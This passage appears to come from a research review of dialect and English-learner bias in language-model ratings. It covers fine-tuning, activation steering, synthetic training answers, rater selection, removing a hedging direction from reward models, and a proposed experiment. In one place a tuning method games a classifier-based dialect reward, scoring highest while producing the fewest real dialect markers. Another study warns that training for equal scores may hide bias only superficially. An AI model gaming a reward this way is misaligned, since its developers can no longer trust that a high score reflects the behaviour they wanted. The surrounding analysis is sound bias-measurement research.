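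*DialectLLM* (2026) reports a much larger improvement from fine-tuning on generated conversations in dialect. Accuracy on the first turn rose from 30% to about 90%. Qwen3-8B reached 93% at completing responses after training on only a tenth of the examples. Models can evidently learn dialect patterns quickly, although the same generator produced both the training and test conversations.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares two fixes, fine-tuning and activation steering, in six tuned models. Each model was given the start of a tweet in AAE and chose between a continuation in AAE and one in standard English. Before either fix, the models chose AAE 30% to 44% of the time. Fine-tuning on matching continuations raised this by 6 to 12 percentage points. Activation steering, which requires no training, raised it by 18 to 24 points. To steer a model, the researchers averaged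 the difference between its internal activations for AAE and standard English texts, then added a multiple of that difference while the model was running.

Steering gives a model no new examples to learn from. Its success suggests that the models could already continue a tweet in AAE but favoured standard English, which is some evidence against gaps in the training data as the cause of this preference. Steering also made the models more consistent when they labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Phi-4 gave both versions of a tweet the same label 74% of the time before steering, 78% after fine-tuning and 86% with steering. But the labels describe a tweet's mood, and the researchers did not have the models rate the writers.

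### Adding students' answers

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained BERT, an early language model, to score eighth-graders' answers to 21 science questions on a scale of 0 to 2. For each question, they trained four versions, using answers from English learners only, other students only, the natural mix of both, or equal numbers of each. They then compared the gap between the two groups' average scores from each version with the gap in human scorers' marks.

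On the six questions with the most data, even the version trained on no answers by English learners produced a median gap of 0.55 points, about the same as the human scorers' 0.54, whereas the missing-speech view would predict a wider gap. Guo and colleagues also report no distortion on five questions with about 1,000 learner answers each, but with only five questions, their statistical test couldn't have reached the usual threshold for significance, whatever the scores.

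The mix did matter on the ten questions with only about 200 learner answers. The gap was 0.49 points for the human scorers, 0.47 for the model trained on the natural mix, 0.37 for the one trained on equal numbers, and 0.14 for the one trained on learner answers alone. But the learner-only model scored only 54% of answers correctly, compared with 76% for the natural mix, and a model that gives nearly everyone the same score will show hardly any gap. The model trained on equal numbers was as accurate as the natural mix, so its narrower gap is harder to attribute to poor scoring. Whether it was fairer depends on whether the human scorers had been too harsh on English learners.

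Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, studied an even scarcer kind of answer, one by an English learner that earns the top score. They trained BERT on 1% of the available answers to each of five questions from the same science test, then added 20 top-scoring learner answers. In one version, the added answers were real. In another, GPT-4o had rewritten strong answers by other students in the style of an English learner. The table shows how many points each model added to the human scorers' gap:

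| Question | Nothing added | 20 real answers | 20 synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.003 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.001 |

The reductions from synthetic answers were statistically clear on questions 1 and 5 but not, for example, on question 3. Accuracy hardly changed. Copying the top-scoring learner answers already in the sample didn't help consistently, so the model seems to have needed new wording rather than more copies of the same answers. Of all these experiments, this one best supports the idea that a shortage of a group's writing can lower the ratings it receives. But the effect was tiny, less than 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Oddly, synthetic answers nearly closed the gap on question 5, while real ones barely changed it.

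*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) offers some evidence against the missing-speech view. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 480 essays and checked whether it favoured writers whose first language was more common in that set. If anything, it favoured writers whose first language was less common. The correlation across 11 languages was −0.43, though with so few languages the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.2. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of the essays (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their level and Spanish speakers above it. The result doesn't cover the base model's training text, which may have contained far more writing by some of these groups than by others.

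### Training a model to give equal ratings

A developer could also train a model to close the rating gap without first finding its cause. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* describes an attempt to do this with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained the model to give AAE versions of tweets the same scores it had given the standard English versions on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The prompts were about the tweets rather than their writers, but it is hard to call a tweet lazy without also judging its writer.

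When the model rated the tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half of the traits, though the paper's sections are inconsistent about which ones. When the model saw both versions together, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, including intelligence and articulation. A model that had learned to ignore dialect should have improved in both settings. The researchers warn that training for equal scores may produce "superficial alignment" and leave the source of the bias in place.

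### Changing the raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested the effect of changing who gives the feedback. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge an unfiltered chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

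Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These group differences come from an ordinal regression, so the percentages probably describe odds rather than points on the scale.

The researchers then tuned seven models on different selections of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers, and these were the main differences:

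| What varied | Quality scored | Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Emotional awareness | Liberal instead of conservative | +0.049 |
| Raters | Emotional awareness | White instead of Black | +0.046 |
| Raters | Toxicity | Women instead of men | −0.035 |
| Rating scale | Toxicity | Five points instead of two | −0.044 |
| Disagreement | Toxicity | All ratings kept instead of a majority vote | −0.084 |
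| Tuning method | Toxicity | DPO instead of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | −0.139 |

(A difference of 0.01 is one percentage point.)

The choice of raters changed the models' answers, as the view about raters predicts, but it mattered less than how the researchers combined the ratings. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untuned model. Averaging the ratings cut it by 0.229, a majority vote by 0.158, one randomly chosen rating per answer by 0.146, and unanimous ratings alone by 0.039. Some of these differences are probably due to the amount of data, because only about 260 answers had unanimous ratings. But the amount of data can't easily explain why averaging did better than a majority vote, since both methods reduce each answer to one rating. A majority vote discards how strongly people felt and what the minority thought. If most raters found a hedged account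 slightly less believable and a few found it much more believable, a vote would record only that it was less believable.

It is less clear whether any group's feedback made the models better. Black participants gave the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet models tuned on their ratings scored lower on it. GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but they may fit some groups' ideas of emotional awareness better than others'.

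Tuning on ratings of emotional awareness also lowered toxicity by about 0.15, so something the raters had in common spread from one quality to another. Differences between groups didn't spread in this way. For instance, models tuned on liberal and conservative ratings of emotional awareness were about equally toxic. If the same is true of credibility norms, a norm that most raters share, such as a dislike of doubt, would be more likely to spread from a model's writing to its judgments of people than one that divides raters. Ali and colleagues measured only the models' own answers, so their experiment can't show whether either kind of norm affects ratings of speakers.

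Researchers at Stanford tested whether raters also pass on their opinions to a model. They took neutral conversations from PRISM and used DPO to tune four copies of a small model, each on the preferences of raters from one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. They compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of people in each country. No model agreed reliably more with its own raters' country than with the others. The American-tuned model used more colons and the British-tuned one more question marks, but a classifier could tell their texts apart only about 53% of the time, close to guessing. The model had only half a billion parameters and there were about 600 pairs of answers per country, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

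### Changing the reward

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the penalty for hedging from their five reward models. A reward model computes a list of numbers, its activations, for each answer before it gives a score. The researchers averaged these over hedged answers and over direct ones, and treated the difference between the averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed that direction:

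$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $p$ is the hedging direction scaled to length 1, and $p \cdot h$ measures how far the answer lies along that direction. $\alpha$ sets how much of that component to remove. If $h$ is (3, 4) and $p$ is (1, 0), then $\alpha = 1$ gives (0, 4), and the first axis can no longer affect the score.

All five reward models then penalised hedging less. They still scored direct answers above hedged ones on questions they could answer correctly, but began to score hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

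In another test, the researchers labelled answers as having low, medium or high confidence and checked whether a reward model favoured higher labels on the questions it got right. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at $\alpha = 1$, then fell to 0.01 at $\alpha = 1.5$. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at $\alpha = 1$. The activations that carry a bias towards confidence therefore also carry information about when confidence is justified.

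Some preferences were hard to correct this way. The researchers couldn't reduce reward models' agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm.

Fein and colleagues did not try to remove a penalty for dialect. The method might work for this, since Yang found that models' internal states show whether a text is in AAE. But removing the direction for AAE would not teach a reward model what "finna" means, so the lower accuracy on AAE that Mire and colleagues found might remain.

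*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tests two ways of correcting the reward and measures their effect on the tuned model. PPO-M trains the reward model on answers with explicit confidence scores. PPO-C adjusts rewards during feedback tuning by comparing each one with a running average of past rewards. Both methods brought models' stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy, with performance comparable to ordinary tuning. Correcting the reward can therefore change how a model describes its own certainty, but the experiments did not test how it rates other people's certainty.

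A new reward can also miss its target. Painter and colleagues rewarded models for using features of Australian, Indian or Northern British English, which a classifier counted. The tuning method that optimised most aggressively for this reward scored highest on it, but produced the fewest recognisable dialect markers in all three model families.

### Why a repair doesn't prove the cause

Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. In the same way, new raters could close a rating gap that came from missing data. Suppose a model understands standard English well enough to tell honest alibis from false ones but can't do so in AAE. Half the speakers in each dialect are honest, and the model rates credibility from 1 to 5:

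| | Honest speakers | Dishonest speakers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| AAE, original raters | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| AAE, more generous raters | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Replacing the raters cut the average gap from 0.4 to zero. But the model still rates honest AAE speakers one point below honest speakers of standard English, and it now rates dishonest AAE speakers one point above dishonest speakers of standard English. An auditor who checked only the averages would conclude that the original raters had caused the problem and that replacing them had solved it.

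Added data can mislead in the opposite way, by teaching a model new norms along with new speech. Wang, Wu and colleagues added 20 answers, all with the top score, so BERT could have learned to associate an English learner's style with high marks instead of learning to read it better. For one of their tuning methods, Painter and colleagues marked dialect versions of answers as preferred and the standard English originals as rejected, which teaches a model to favour dialect as well as recognise it. If a rating gap shrank after either kind of training, exposure to the speech might not be the reason.

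A failed fix doesn't rule out a possible cause either. Twenty million tokens is very little compared with the trillions in a modern base model's training text, and a larger or better-chosen addition might work.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better experiment would extend the two-by-two design, changing the raters and the reward separately as well as the data. It could use an open base model such as OLMo, whose developers publish its training data:

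1. **Data:** Continue the base model's training on 20 million tokens of transcribed everyday conversation in AAE. Train a second copy on the same amount of standard English conversation, and a third on AAE from song lyrics and company social media accounts.
2. **Raters:** Give all three copies the same fine-tuning. Have AAE speakers and people who don't speak it compare the same pairs of answers, including answers that assess a person, and train a separate reward model on each panel's choices.
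3. **Reward:** Tune each copy with each reward model, once as it is and once with the direction for AAE removed. This makes 12 models.

Each model would then rate how credible the speakers of 500 alibis are, with half the alibis true and each one in both AAE and standard English. AAE speakers should write both versions, and the model should see them separately. It should be free to decline to rate a speaker and should also answer factual questions, such as when the speaker woke up. If the differences in ratings within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the change in the average gap from one model to another would have a standard error of about 0.05, small enough to detect a change of 0.15 points most of the time. The researchers should repeat the training with several random seeds, because the spread between runs in Wang, Wu and colleagues' experiment was often as large as the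 effect.

If adding everyday AAE improved the factual answers and narrowed the gap mainly on alibis the model had misread, the likely cause would be too little AAE in the training data. If both kinds of AAE improved the factual answers but only everyday AAE narrowed the gap, the associations in the text would matter more than the amount of it. If the model already understood the alibis and the gap changed only with the panel, that would suggest the raters' norms were the cause. If the model mostly declined to assess AAE speakers whatever was changed, researchers should look for a fairness norm in the fine-tuning data, which all 12 models share. If the average gap closed but the ratings still failed to separate true alibis from false ones, the change would only have hidden the problem.
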